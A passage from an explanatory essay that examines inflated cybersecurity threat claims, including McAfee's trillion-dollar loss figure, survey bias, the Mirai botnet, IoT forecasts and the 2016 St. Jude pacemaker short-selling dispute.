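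The paper then describes who stood to gain from the warnings. Analysts expected the federal government to be spending $10.5 billion a year on information security by 2015, and Lockheed Martin, Boeing and other arms manufacturers had opened cybersecurity divisions as they prepared for cuts elsewhere. Mike McConnell, a former head of the National Security Agency, was a vice-president of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton when he warned in the Washington Post that the country was losing a cyberwar. Two senators quoted him at the start of an article promoting their own cybersecurity bill. Politicians had local reasons too, as communities in 18 states competed to host the military's new Cyber Command, and Bossier City, Louisiana, started building an $11 million "cyber fortress" with a moat.

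Their best example of how self-interest can distort an estimate comes from the Cold War. Around 1960 the US Air Force, which wanted money for missiles, estimated that the Soviet Union had between 500 and 1,000 long-range missiles, while the CIA estimated 50. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Soviets had fewer than 100.

The critics also had a position to defend. Much of their paper argues against regulating the internet, and a Mercatus colleague praised it on Technology Liberation Front, a blog "dedicated to keeping politicians' hands off the 'net". He advised readers to ask what people who call for regulation stand to gain, but the same question applies to opponents of regulation. The paper also contains at least one error, placing Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Bushehr, the site of a power station, instead of Natanz. But its findings about the two blackouts come from published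 investigations and don't depend on its view of regulation.

### The reply from Princeton

The paper soon drew a response, *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. The response accepts that Clarke's book contains technical errors and has a "somewhat hysterical" tone, that officials classify too much, and that large defence contractors often cared more about revenue than about solving security problems. But it argues that the contractors' greed could not have created those problems, because researchers had been discussing them long before the contractors arrived.

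He also thinks the critics ask for the wrong kind of proof. Nobody demands an accurate count of foreign spies before paying for the CIA. The public relies on people who understand spying, and he thinks it should rely on security experts in the same way. This is reasonable for establishing that a threat exists. But the critics dispute whether the experts can be trusted on how large it is, since many of them were selling something.

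His third argument is that whatever can happen by accident can also happen on purpose, so the 2003 blackout, which was an accident, proved that a deliberate attack could do the same. This shows that an attack is possible, but not how likely it is or whether an attacker could find and reproduce the conditions of that afternoon, which included overgrown trees touching power lines.

His claim that attackers had already struck infrastructure such as water systems is better supported. In the best-documented case, in 2000, a disgruntled contractor in Queensland used a radio and a laptop to make pumping stations release some 800,000 litres of sewage. In the published version of their paper, the critics do not dispute that such attacks happen, but they say that Clarke and Knake's verifiable evidence consisted mostly of denial-of-service attacks.

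The two sides were closer than their titles suggest. In their April 2011 working paper, Brito and Watkins complained of a lack of clear public evidence for a "serious threat". In the journal version, they called the risks from criminals and hostile states "no doubt real and pressing" and limited the complaint to doomsday threats. They also gave Stuxnet as an example of the kind of evidence that would satisfy them. The worm, discovered in 2010, had sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and anyone with the skill could analyze its code.

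### How McAfee reached a trillion dollars

The trillion-dollar figure came from the antivirus company McAfee. Its founder had given reporters the five million figure for the Michelangelo virus, but he left long before the company produced this one. Maass and Rajagopalan (2012), journalists at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, traced how the company arrived at its estimate.

In 2008 McAfee commissioned a survey of executives about data theft and put one of its public relations officials, Sal Viveros, in charge. Researchers at Purdue University analysed the answers and helped write the report, which stated that the average company had lost $4.6 million in intellectual property in 2008. McAfee launched the report on 29 January 2009 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The accompanying press release said that companies worldwide had lost more than $1 trillion, a figure that did not appear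 in the report.

Viveros later explained that people kept asking for a total, so a group of McAfee's technology, marketing and sales staff worked one out. They multiplied the average loss by the number of similar companies in the countries surveyed. At $4.6 million each, it takes about 217,000 companies to reach a trillion dollars. By this account, the total covered only the countries surveyed, but the press release described it as worldwide.

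The estimate's starting point, an average loss of $4.6 million per company, was also weak. The press release, as finanzen.at (2009) carried it, put the surveyed companies' combined loss at $4.6 billion, which implies exactly 1,000 companies. Purdue University described a survey of about 800 companies in seven countries, which would have lost $3.7 billion at that average. Shankar's *Symposium Summary* records that when someone at a Purdue symposium asked how the team had estimated the $4.6 million, Jackie Rees, one of the researchers, replied that they had taken a rolling average while bearing in mind that people underestimate problems. It is unclear whether this means they adjusted the answers upwards. Her colleague Karthik Kannan told the same audience that they had been unable to put a dollar value on lost information.

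Most of the contributors who commented on the trillion-dollar figure disowned it. Rees, by then Rees Ulmer, told ProPublica that she had objected when she saw a draft of the press release, and had almost certainly called the number unsupportable. Viveros denied that Purdue had told McAfee this. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor listed as a contributor, called the figure's intellectual quality "below abysmal". Augusto Paes de Barros, a Brazilian consultant and another contributor, wrote within days that nothing in the report could lead to such a number. Eugene Spafford, who led the Purdue centre, was "kind of appalled", yet the press release quoted him. Security Today's *Study* (2009) printed his remark that companies were "grossly underestimating" their losses directly before the claim by McAfee's chief executive that a trillion was a conservative estimate, so a reader would naturally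 have thought Spafford was vouching for the figure.

Melissa Hathaway, who ran President Obama's cybersecurity review in spring 2009, was comfortable with the trillion-dollar figure because it seemed to come from Purdue. Her review cited it with a footnote to the press release, and Obama used it in a speech on 29 May, softened to "up to $1 trillion". Hathaway stopped using the figure after looking into it, but General Keith Alexander, the head of the National Security Agency, was still quoting it in July 2012 while urging Congress to pass a cybersecurity law.

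Alexander also said that intellectual property theft cost American companies $250 billion a year, and credited the antivirus company Symantec. ProPublica found that Symantec had taken the number from elsewhere, with a faulty footnote, and traced it to a 2003 speech by the director of the FBI. The FBI said that it had not produced the figure and pointed to a Justice Department document crediting the US Trade Representative. That office said the figure came from industry and pointed to a US Chamber of Commerce paper that credited the FBI, so each body had relied on another's use of the number.

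In 2013 McAfee paid CSIS for a better estimate, which McAfee presented as an end to what CSIS (2013) described as "years of guesswork". CSIS put the annual American loss at $100 billion and, according to TechZone360's *McAfee-Sponsored CSIS Study Links Cybercrime to Job Loss* (2013), the worldwide loss at $100 billion to $500 billion. That range is a tenth to a half of the old trillion-dollar figure. Its low end equals the American loss alone, which would leave nothing for other countries, so the range cannot have been very exact.

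Firms soon published large totals again. Dark Reading's *Massive Changes to Tech and Platforms, But Cybercrime?* reported that by 2019 one firm was putting the annual cost of cybercrime at about $1 trillion and another was forecasting $6 trillion by 2021. In 2021, cybercrime researcher Gary Warner came across a sentence that attributed all $6 trillion to ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. In *Say $6 Trillion Again ... I DARE you*, Warner (2021) called the $6 trillion figure a marketing number.

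### Why loss surveys run high

McAfee's calculation, like the Michelangelo estimate, was flawed because it assumed that a surveyed group was typical of a much larger one. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) describes a further weakness of loss surveys. A few people suffer most of the losses, nobody verifies the answers, and a false answer can raise the total without limit but lower it only a little.

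Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people in a country of 200 million, so each answer represents 200,000 people. Twenty respondents have each lost $200 to online fraud, which scales up to a national loss of $800 million. If one more person wrongly claims to have lost $50,000, that answer adds $10 billion and makes the national estimate 13.5 times too large. Forgotten losses cannot cancel this error, because even if all twenty victims forgot theirs, the estimate would fall by only $800 million.

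The US Federal Trade Commission threw out two of the 4,917 answers to its 2006 identity theft survey, which would have raised the estimated total from $15.6 billion to $52.9 billion. One of the two respondents had reported losing $999,999 through "theft of intellectual property". The higher total would have been close to the $47 billion and $54 billion estimated in the commission's surveys published in 2004 and 2008. This doesn't prove that those surveys included similar answers, but an estimate that two people can triple is a poor guide to the trend.

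Surveys about sex are a rare case where this kind of error can be checked. Men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male ones, but the averages must be equal in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women. The gap almost disappears among the 90 per cent of respondents who claim fewer than 20 partners, so most of it comes from a small number of men who claim very many.

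Surveys are even less reliable for rare crimes. If 1 per cent of people have suffered a crime and 1 per cent habitually make things up, as many as half of the reported cases may be invented. Victims may also be more likely to respond, and if they are five times as likely as other people, the crime will look about five times as common as it is. One commercial survey in 2007 put the share of people who fell for phishing (being tricked into revealing their passwords) at ten times the estimates made without surveys. Another survey reached 4,000 people, but its figures on phishing losses came from about three of them.

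Even honest surveys can underestimate cybercrime losses. A small survey will usually miss the few victims with the largest losses, and companies may not know that someone has copied their files, or may hide it. Florêncio and Herley conclude that the surveys they examined are unreliable, so the true cost could in principle be higher. Both worked for Microsoft, which might have welcomed smaller estimates because criminals constantly attacked its software, but their argument is arithmetic that readers can check. They recommend ignoring any survey that does not publish its methods, and McAfee published no method for its trillion-dollar figure for three years. They also recommend comparing the median loss with the average, because a large gap shows that a handful of answers dominate.

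### Counting one crime at a time

In 2011 Britain's Cabinet Office published an estimate by Detica, a subsidiary of the arms manufacturer BAE, that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Debunking cybercrime myths* (2012), a post by the Cambridge security group, readers greeted it "with derision", and the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser asked the group for more defensible numbers. The largest part of Detica's total was stolen intellectual property, which it estimated as a share of companies' turnover (University of Cambridge slides, 2012). McAfee's trillion-dollar figure also rested on stolen intellectual property, which is among the hardest losses to measure because a thief who copies a design leaves the original in place and may never make money from it.

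In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2012) recorded what was and was not known about the direct losses, indirect costs and defence costs of each main type of crime. They separated old crimes that now happen online, such as tax fraud, from crimes that could not exist without computers. Where they had data for only one country, they scaled it up by the size of the economy, which Levi, one of the team, admits is fairly crude. They claimed little more than to have the orders of magnitude right.

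Clayton (2019), another co-author, summarised the results per person. Tax and benefit fraud cost hundreds of dollars, and older frauds that had moved online, such as bank fraud, cost tens of dollars. Purely computer-based crime cost about ten cents, a thousandth of the roughly $100 spent on defence. The team argued that governments should spend less on antivirus software and more on catching criminals because, according to the University of Cambridge summary, a small number of gangs were behind many incidents.

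The thousand-to-one ratio does not prove that people overspend on defence. Defences also protect against larger frauds, and they may be why losses are low, just as the millennium repairs may have been. To judge whether spending is too high, one would have to know how much crime the last dollar prevented, which a table of costs does not show. The estimates are still more useful than a single total, because a reader who doubts the figure for one crime can reject it and keep the others. One author had worked for Symantec, but most were academics, and their main finding was that readers should buy less from the security industry.

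The team repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and found much the same pattern, even though most people had switched from PCs to smartphones. Victim surveys in several countries also confirmed a 2012 guess that about half of all property crime, by volume and by value, had moved online. So the people who had done most to discredit the trillion-dollar figure also reported that cybercrime was very common.

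### What came instead of doom

On 23 December 2015 intruders took control of operators' computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened the circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Investigators, including a team from the US government, published accounts of how the intruders had done it, so the attack met the standard of evidence that Stuxnet had set. Hackers could black out homes, as Clarke and Knake had said, but staff restored power in one to six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

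A second attack, in December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time the malware itself sent the commands to the grid equipment. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable the devices that prevent damage when power returns, but failed because of mistakes in their code. Dragos gains if such attacks look dangerous, but other researchers also had copies of the malware to examine.

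The costliest attack began in June 2017, when hackers hid a destructive program called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian tax software. American prosecutors later identified the hackers as Russian military intelligence officers. The program spread through the networks of multinationals with offices in Ukraine and wiped their computers. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. That estimate also comes from a government with a case to make, but Maersk, Merck and FedEx each reported losses of hundreds of millions of dollars to their shareholders, whom they had little reason to alarm. NotPetya did serious harm to businesses, but the White House estimate is only about one-hundredth of the trillion dollars that companies were supposedly losing every year.

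Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 came closer than any earlier conflict to the war that Clarke and Knake had imagined. About an hour before the troops crossed the border, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems that the Ukrainian military, among others, relied on. Other attackers wiped government computers. In April, defenders removed malware from an electricity company's systems before it could cut off the power. But Russia did most of its damage to the grid with missiles and drones.

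Good defence explains part of this, and the prevention paradox applies, because Ukraine had been under attack for eight years and had help from Western governments and companies. But some attacks succeeded, so defence can't be the whole explanation. In December 2023 hackers crippled Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, and cut off about 24 million subscribers, many for days. This was the scale of attack that forecasters had warned about, yet Ukraine kept fighting, and people bought SIM cards from rival networks.

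Criminals did more harm to everyday life than the enemy states that the doom forecasts mostly warned about. In May 2021 ransomware got into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, and panic buying emptied petrol stations across the south-east. That month another gang forced Ireland's health service back to paper records for weeks. A 2024 attack on Synnovis, which tests blood for London hospitals, postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and a year later one of those hospitals said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Health researchers at the University of Minnesota, who had no commercial interest in the result, estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on American hospitals had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over about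 five years.

| What the forecasts described | Closest event | How it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| A nationwide blackout that engineers cannot end | 225,000 Ukrainian customers without power, 2015 | It was regional and lasted up to six hours |
| Several thousand deaths at once | Dozens of deaths after attacks on American hospitals, 2016–2021 | Delayed care caused them, over years |
| Ruined financial records and economic chaos | NotPetya, 2017, at over $10 billion | Individual companies lost money, but markets kept working |
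| Cities without food or fuel | Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | The shutdown lasted less than a week |

More recent official assessments describe frequent and expensive attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre counted 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. It classed 18 of the incidents it handled as highly significant. Like any agency, the centre gains from alarm, and better reporting could explain some of the increase. Separately, a non-profit body that grades cyber incidents for insurers estimated that the attack that stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover in September 2025 cost the British economy about £1.9 billion. Unlike McAfee, it published a range and its assumptions.

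One old forecast now has better support than it had in 2010. Clarke and Knake claimed, without offering proof, that China had planted "logic bombs", programs that wait for a signal to do damage, throughout the American grid. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that Chinese state hackers had been inside the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies, in some cases for at least five years. They described the methods in enough detail for other companies to search for the same intruders. They documented access but no planted bombs. The agencies inferred that the hackers meant to cause disruption in a crisis, and China rejects that inference. The American intelligence agencies' annual assessment of March 2025 repeated the warning, still without a date.

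Attackers can use that kind of access. On 29 December 2025, a cyberattack hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. Poland's national computer emergency team reported in January 2026 that the attackers had destroyed equipment and cut the farms' contact with the grid operator, but that the electricity and heat had stayed on.

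## Insecure connected devices and the Mirai botnet

The attackers in Poland got into some of the equipment they destroyed by using its default password, which the manufacturer sets at the factory and often prints in the manual. Security researchers had warned about default passwords for years, mostly on cheaper products such as home routers, security cameras and video recorders. These belong to the Internet of Things (IoT), the industry's name for everyday objects that contain a computer and a network connection. In autumn 2016, attackers used hundreds of thousands of these devices to knock some of the world's best-known websites offline. Researchers measured the attack in enough detail to test the warnings against it.

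### Why the devices were unsafe

A manufacturer saves money by giving every camera of one model the same password, but anyone who knows that password can log in to every camera that still uses it. Many owners never change it, and on some models they could not, because the manufacturer had written it into the software.

Nobody repaired the devices after sale either. Bruce Schneier, a well-known American cryptographer and security writer, explained why in the Wired article *The Internet of Things Is Wildly Insecure* (2014). Typically, he wrote, one company makes a router's chip, another builds the router and a third puts its brand on the box. Profit margins are thin, and each company moves on to its next product once the router ships. He cited a survey of home routers whose software components were four to five years older than the routers. Some of the code came without its source, so nobody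 else could fix it, and when a patch did exist, owners had to find and install it themselves.

Buyers had little reason to demand better security, because a hijacked camera usually keeps working and the harm falls on the attacker's target, who has no connection to the owner or the manufacturer. In October 2016 Schneier, quoted in Slashdot's *We Need To Save the Internet From the Internet of Things*, argued that these economics would keep the devices insecure.

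### Schneier's warning and his interests

His 2014 essay predicted a "security disaster" once hackers noticed that routers were easier to break into than computers. He gave no date, but thought it would take only some easy-to-use tools for "script kiddies", novices who run programs that other people have written. He cited a researcher who had broken into half of the 30 home routers he examined, and criminals in Brazil who had hijacked 4.5 million routers for financial fraud. He did not mention a precedent from 2012, when an anonymous researcher illegally took over about 420,000 devices by trying default passwords and used them to survey the internet.

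Nine days after the essay appeared, Schneier (2014) reprinted it in his newsletter and announced in the same issue that he was joining Co3 Systems as chief technology officer. Co3, which he had advised for about a year, sold software that helps companies organise their response to a break-in. He had also written 12 books and had more than 250,000 readers, so he benefited in a general way when people worried about security. But in the essay he asked for automatic updates, open-source software and pressure on manufacturers and internet providers. Co3 sold none of these, and would arguably do better if the routers stayed insecure.

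Some colleagues still thought Schneier overdid it. In January 2018 Daniel Miessler, another security specialist, grouped him with people who enjoy invitations to talk about "doom and gloom". Miessler agreed that the devices were insecure but thought this was obvious. He added that electricity had burned down houses when it was new and had been worth having anyway. Schneier replied in *Daniel Miessler on My Writings about IoT Security* (2018) that he did not want to stop the IoT, and promised to reread the manuscript of his next book with the criticism in mind. That book, *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, came out in September 2018.

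### Seventy per cent of ten devices

Miessler was in a weak position to complain about alarm, because he had co-written the study behind one of the most alarming numbers of the year. In July 2014 HP announced that 70 per cent of the most commonly used IoT devices contained vulnerabilities. HP's *Internet of Things Research Study* (2014) based all its percentages on ten devices, apparently one each of ten kinds, from televisions to garage door openers. Even if HP had picked them at random, a result of seven in ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent.

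The headline does not match HP's results either. In the full report, 70 per cent is the share of devices that did not encrypt their communications, while 80 per cent accepted weak passwords. HP counted weak passwords as a vulnerability in its press release, so at least eight of the ten devices had one. The 70 per cent figure was therefore too low for the devices HP tested, and HP had little basis for applying it to devices it had not tested. The company disclosed the sample size and argued that the ten devices' results were similar enough to indicate the state of the market.

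In the press release, HP also recommended Fortify on Demand, the service it had used to test the devices, and invited readers to its booth at a security conference. SiliconANGLE's *The Internet of deadly things* (2014) said that 70 per cent of IoT devices had weaknesses that hackers could easily exploit, and mentioned only afterwards that HP had tested ten devices. Within six weeks, *Internet of things a potential security disaster* (September 2014) applied the 70 per cent to internet-connected devices in general and left out the sample size.

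It is hard to say whether the number was right, because HP counted everything from missing encryption to poor handling of personal data. The finding about passwords came closest to what happened two years later, but HP had tested whether owners could choose a weak password, whereas the 2016 attackers relied on factory-set passwords.

### Gartner's forecasts for 2020

HP's study also used a forecast from Gartner, whose percentages had circulated before the year 2000. Gartner (2013) expected 26 billion connected things by 2020, not counting PCs, tablets and smartphones, up from 0.9 billion in 2009. Gartner (2014) repeated the figure, Gartner (2015) lowered it to 20.8 billion and Gartner (2017) to 20.4 billion. In 2020, IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* counted about 12 billion, less than half the original forecast.

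IoT Analytics, a different firm that may count differently, expected only 21.1 billion devices by the end of 2025, according to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025). IoT Business News' *Global IoT device connections to reach 11.7 billion in 2020* reports that the firm had predicted 30 billion for 2025, so its own forecasting was not much better. Market researchers sell to companies that hope for a large market, whether they make the devices or the products that protect them, so few of their customers object to an overestimate. The error matters less to the security warning than it may seem, since 12 billion badly protected devices are still a great many.

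Gartner (2016) made a bolder prediction, that by 2020 more than a quarter of identified attacks on companies would involve the IoT. Nobody seems to have tested it, and doing so would be difficult, because companies identify only the attacks they look for and Gartner's announcement did not define "involve". In the same announcement, Gartner forecast that the world would spend $348 million on IoT security in 2016 and $547 million in 2018. Gartner (2018) put spending in those years at $342 million and $559 million excluding professional services, which the earlier forecast probably also left out, and at $912 million and $1,506 million including them. On that basis, the forecast of spending held up much better than the forecast of devices.

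### What Mirai did

Mirai was a program that spread itself from device to device. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for machines that accepted remote logins, then tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62. If one worked, the attackers' server installed Mirai on the new device, which began searching too. The infected devices formed a botnet, a network of hijacked machines controlled by one operator. Attackers used them mainly for denial of service, the flooding technique used on Estonia in 2007.

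*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, a 2017 study by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, tracked the botnet from its appearance on 1 August 2016. Mirai infected almost 65,000 devices within 20 hours. The number stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 in September and peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, after a new version began exploiting a flaw in home routers. By the end of February 2017, about 100,000 devices were still infected.

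The researchers counted with a "network telescope", a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that records whatever traffic arrives. Mirai's search reached these addresses too, and its probes were recognizable because one number in each, which is normally random, matched the address the probe was going to. This would happen by chance about once in 4.3 billion packets, so the researchers expected some 86 accidental matches in seven months of data, but they found 116.2 billion matches.

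Those probes came from 55.4 million different addresses. Internet providers regularly give their customers new addresses, so a single camera can appear under many of them. The researchers warned against treating this total as the botnet's size and instead counted only the devices that were probing at the start of each hour. A company that wanted a frightening number could truthfully have reported the 55 million, which was more than 90 times the real peak. Eight of the 19 authors worked for Akamai, Cloudflare or Google, which all protect websites against such attacks, so choosing the smaller number went against their commercial interest.

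On 21 September 2016 Mirai hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the average attack on his site since 2012. The French hosting company OVH came under attack in the same week. On 21 October Mirai attacked Dyn, which ran part of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Amazon, GitHub, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter became hard or impossible to reach for many users. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably after gaming services such as PlayStation, and that the other sites were affected because they also used Dyn. A month later a version of Mirai tried to infect Deutsche Telekom's routers, and the attempt cut off about 900,000 customers.

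Some accounts overstated Mirai's size. Schneier (2017) wrote that "millions" of devices took part in the attack on Dyn. Dyn gave the researchers about 107,000 attacking addresses, of which 71 per cent matched Mirai's, and the whole botnet never exceeded 600,000 devices. News reports claimed that Mirai had taken all of Liberia offline. The researchers confirmed 616 attacks on one Liberian phone company but could not say whether the whole country had gone offline, and Krebs doubted that it had.

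### How well the warnings fitted

Mirai confirmed the main points of the 2014 warning. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5 per cent of the infected devices, while half of the targets were in the United States, so the attacks seldom harmed the devices' owners. The attackers were close to Schneier's script kiddies. Three Americans aged about 20, who had started out attacking Minecraft servers, pleaded guilty in 2017 to creating the botnet. One of them had published the code in September 2016, and within months the researchers could distinguish 33 separate groups of servers controlling versions of it. Schneier had also argued that internet providers were best placed to act. Telefónica's Colombian network lost 98.5 per cent of its infected devices in five months, probably because the company intervened, and Deutsche Telekom repaired its routers remotely.

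He was less accurate about the method. His essay dealt with software that nobody updates and did not mention default passwords, which were all the original Mirai needed. A new camera with perfect software was just as exposed if it kept its factory password. Mirai also infected well under 1 per cent of the "hundreds of millions" of unpatched devices he described. The earlier botnet of 420,000 devices would have been a better guide to its size.

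### Larger botnets and new laws

In the last quarter of 2025 Cloudflare recorded an attack of 31.4 terabits per second, 50 times the size of the one that hit Krebs, and attributed it to a botnet called Aisuru and its offshoot Kimwolf. Cloudflare sells protection against such attacks and measures them itself, but Microsoft separately reported an Aisuru attack of 15.7 terabits per second that October, from more than 500,000 addresses. Kimwolf runs mostly on cheap Android television boxes, and Synthient, a security start-up, put its size at over two million devices in January 2026. Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, another botnet of Android devices, many of which had the malware installed before purchase.

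| Botnet | Devices | Who counted | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 survey botnet | 420,000 | Its anonymous operator | Mapping the internet |
| Mirai, 2016 | 600,000 at peak | Antonakakis and colleagues | Denial of service |
| Aisuru, 2025 | 1–4 million | Cloudflare | Denial of service |
| Kimwolf, 2025–26 | Over 2 million | Synthient | Denial of service, renting out connections |
| BadBox 2.0, 2025 | Over 10 million | Google, in its lawsuit | Advertising fraud |

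The counts were made using different methods, and nobody has published a measurement of the newer botnets as open as the Mirai study. In March 2026 the US Justice Department, working with Canada and Germany, seized servers behind Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, which it said had infected more than three million devices in total.

Attack traffic has grown fiftyfold, but the damage has not grown in proportion, because the companies that absorb these floods have grown too. The 31.4-terabit attack lasted 35 seconds, and Cloudflare blocked it automatically. When Cloudflare failed on 18 November 2025 and took many websites down with it, its engineers first suspected a giant attack, but the cause was one of the company's own files, which was faulty.

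Lawmakers were slow to require what the warnings had recommended. Since 2020 California has required each connected device to have its own password or make the owner set one. In April 2024 Britain banned universal default passwords and made manufacturers state how long they will supply security updates, though it did not set a minimum. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires security updates, in most cases for at least five years, but most of its duties apply only from December 2027.

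These laws do little about devices already in people's homes, and Aisuru spreads largely through software flaws that better passwords would not fix. In April 2025 its operators broke into the update server of the router maker Totolink and sent out their malware as an official update. Automatic updates are still worth having, as Deutsche Telekom's repair showed, but the servers that send them also need protection.

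### Forecasts of physical harm

In July 2016, before Mirai, Boing Boing (2016) summarised Schneier's argument that networked computers that control physical objects and act without people posed an urgent and unprecedented threat. Headlines such as "The Internet of deadly things" went further. Ten years later, nobody has publicly documented criminals crashing cars remotely, burglars opening thousands of smart locks, or an attack on a patient's pacemaker. Researchers demonstrated ransomware for a thermostat in 2016, but no outbreak followed.

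Precautions may partly explain why some predicted attacks have not happened. In 2015 two researchers remotely disabled a Jeep while a journalist was driving it on a motorway, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Other forecasts looked weaker after further study. Princeton researchers calculated in 2018 that a botnet of air conditioners and water heaters could black out a power grid by switching on at once. A year later a team that included University of Texas engineers added the grid's protective systems to the model and found that such an attack would probably cause local power cuts but not a general collapse.

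Most of the recorded physical harm involves attackers who targeted a particular place. In January 2024 malware tampered with heating controllers in the Ukrainian city of Lviv and left more than 600 apartment buildings cold for two days in freezing weather. According to Dragos, the attackers probably got in through a flaw in a router. That month Ukraine's security service said that Russia had hacked two surveillance cameras in Kyiv and used the pictures to help aim missiles at the city.

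## The pacemaker warning issued by short sellers

Forecasts of physical harm from connected devices often included a hacked pacemaker. On 25 August 2016, the American investment firm Muddy Waters announced that attackers could interfere with heart implants made by St. Jude Medical, a large Minnesota manufacturer, and disclosed that it would make money if St. Jude's share price fell. The vendors and consultants who issued earlier warnings had made money by selling a remedy, but Muddy Waters could profit from the alarm without selling one.

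### How the bet worked

A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses that keep the heart beating at the right rate. An implantable defibrillator can also deliver a powerful shock when the heart falls into a dangerous rhythm. Doctors adjust both devices with a special computer at the clinic. St. Jude also supplied patients with a bedside monitor, the Merlin@home, which read the implant by radio and sent the data to the doctor. MedSec, a company that studies the security of medical equipment, had examined implants from several manufacturers and judged St. Jude's much less secure than its competitors'.

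Researchers who find a vulnerability normally tell the manufacturer privately and give it time to make a repair. MedSec instead went to Muddy Waters about three months before the announcement, according to the Reuters story *St. Jude says report by short sellers 'false and misleading'*. Muddy Waters' founder, Carson Block, then decided to short St. Jude's stock. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number back to return to the lender, making money if the price has dropped and losing money if it has risen. Figures in Pressman (2016), *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*, imply a price of about $82 before the announcement, and the shares fell as low as $75.34 the next day. Anyone who shorted at $82 and bought back at the lowest price would have made more than $6 a share before fees.

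MedSec also had a stake in the bet. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)*, which reproduces the report, MedSec licensed its findings to Muddy Waters, consulted for it and received payment linked to its funds' profits. If MedSec had told St. Jude privately and St. Jude had fixed the flaws without publicity, neither MedSec nor Muddy Waters would have earned anything from the shares. Their profit depended on surprising other investors, which gave both firms a reason to skip the usual private disclosure and to describe the danger in strong terms.

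According to SecurityWeek, MedSec admitted the arrangement was good for its business but said it had not approached St. Jude directly because its chief executive feared the company would bury the problem. SecurityWeek also reported that the Department of Homeland Security had investigated flaws in St. Jude's devices in 2014 and that serious gaps still seemed to remain.

### What Muddy Waters claimed

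Muddy Waters mainly claimed that St. Jude's implants did not properly check who was sending them commands, so an attacker could use a modified bedside monitor to interfere with them. Second-hand monitors cost $35 or less on eBay. Muddy Waters described a "crash" attack that made an implant malfunction and another attack that ran down the battery. It withheld the technical details and said it knew of no imminent threat to patients.

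Its remedies and financial forecast went much further. Muddy Waters wanted St. Jude to switch off the implants' radio link immediately. It saw a "strong possibility" that the company would have to recall its pacemakers, defibrillators and resynchronisation devices, which coordinate the two sides of the heart, and stop selling them for at least two years. These products brought in 46 per cent of St. Jude's revenue in 2015. MedSec had not studied the resynchronisation devices, but Muddy Waters assumed they shared the flaws because they worked with the same monitor. Hemal Nayak, a cardiologist on MedSec's board, was advising his patients to unplug their monitors.

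St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10 per cent during the day and, according to Business Insurance, closed 5 per cent down.

### The denial and the screenshot

St. Jude Medical (2016) replied the next day that the report was "false and misleading". It said most of the findings applied to monitors that had not received its updates. It also said an implant inside a patient could communicate over only about seven feet, not the 50 that Muddy Waters claimed, and that draining the battery at that distance would take hundreds of hours. Muddy Waters had presented a screenshot of red warnings on a clinic computer as evidence of a crash, but St. Jude said the warnings appeared because the implant's wires were not connected to anything.

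Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the last point. *Correlation is Not Causation* (Fu, 2016) describes how they left a St. Jude defibrillator unconnected to heart tissue and produced the same three warnings without attacking it. Their instruments showed that it kept sending 40 pulses a minute, as they had set it to do, so the screenshot was not evidence of a crash. In the University of Michigan's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016), Kevin Fu, the computer scientist who led the work, compared the mistake to forgetting to plug in a keyboard and blaming hackers.

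Fu said he was calling the report inconclusive, not false. His team had not run MedSec's attacks, so its test could not establish whether they worked. Its narrower finding about the screenshot was credible. The team had no financial ties to either side, and Fu had co-founded a medical device security company, which stood to gain more from alarm about the devices than from reassurance.

Robert Graham, a security specialist, was harsher. Pressman quotes his view that Muddy Waters designed the report to scare investors in the short term and that it contained "misleading details and outright lies". He had a point about incentives, because a short seller can profit from a claim that investors believe for only a few days.

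St. Jude's chief executive also attacked the critics' motives, according to the Star Tribune's *Outside research team questions St. Jude hacking claims*. On 7 September the company sued Muddy Waters and MedSec, accusing them of deliberately spreading false information to push down its share price, according to Fortune's *Medical Supplier St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters* (2016).

### Tests paid for by the defence

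The lawsuit led to the first outside test of the attacks. Muddy Waters's lawyers hired Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, which brought in four outside specialists to work with its staff. One of them, the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green, later described the work in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. The team watched MedSec send commands to a defibrillator from a modified bedside monitor. In less than three hours, the team then modified a second monitor and did the same from several feet away. The monitor was supposed only to collect data, but the testers could use it to switch off the implant's treatment or trigger a shock.

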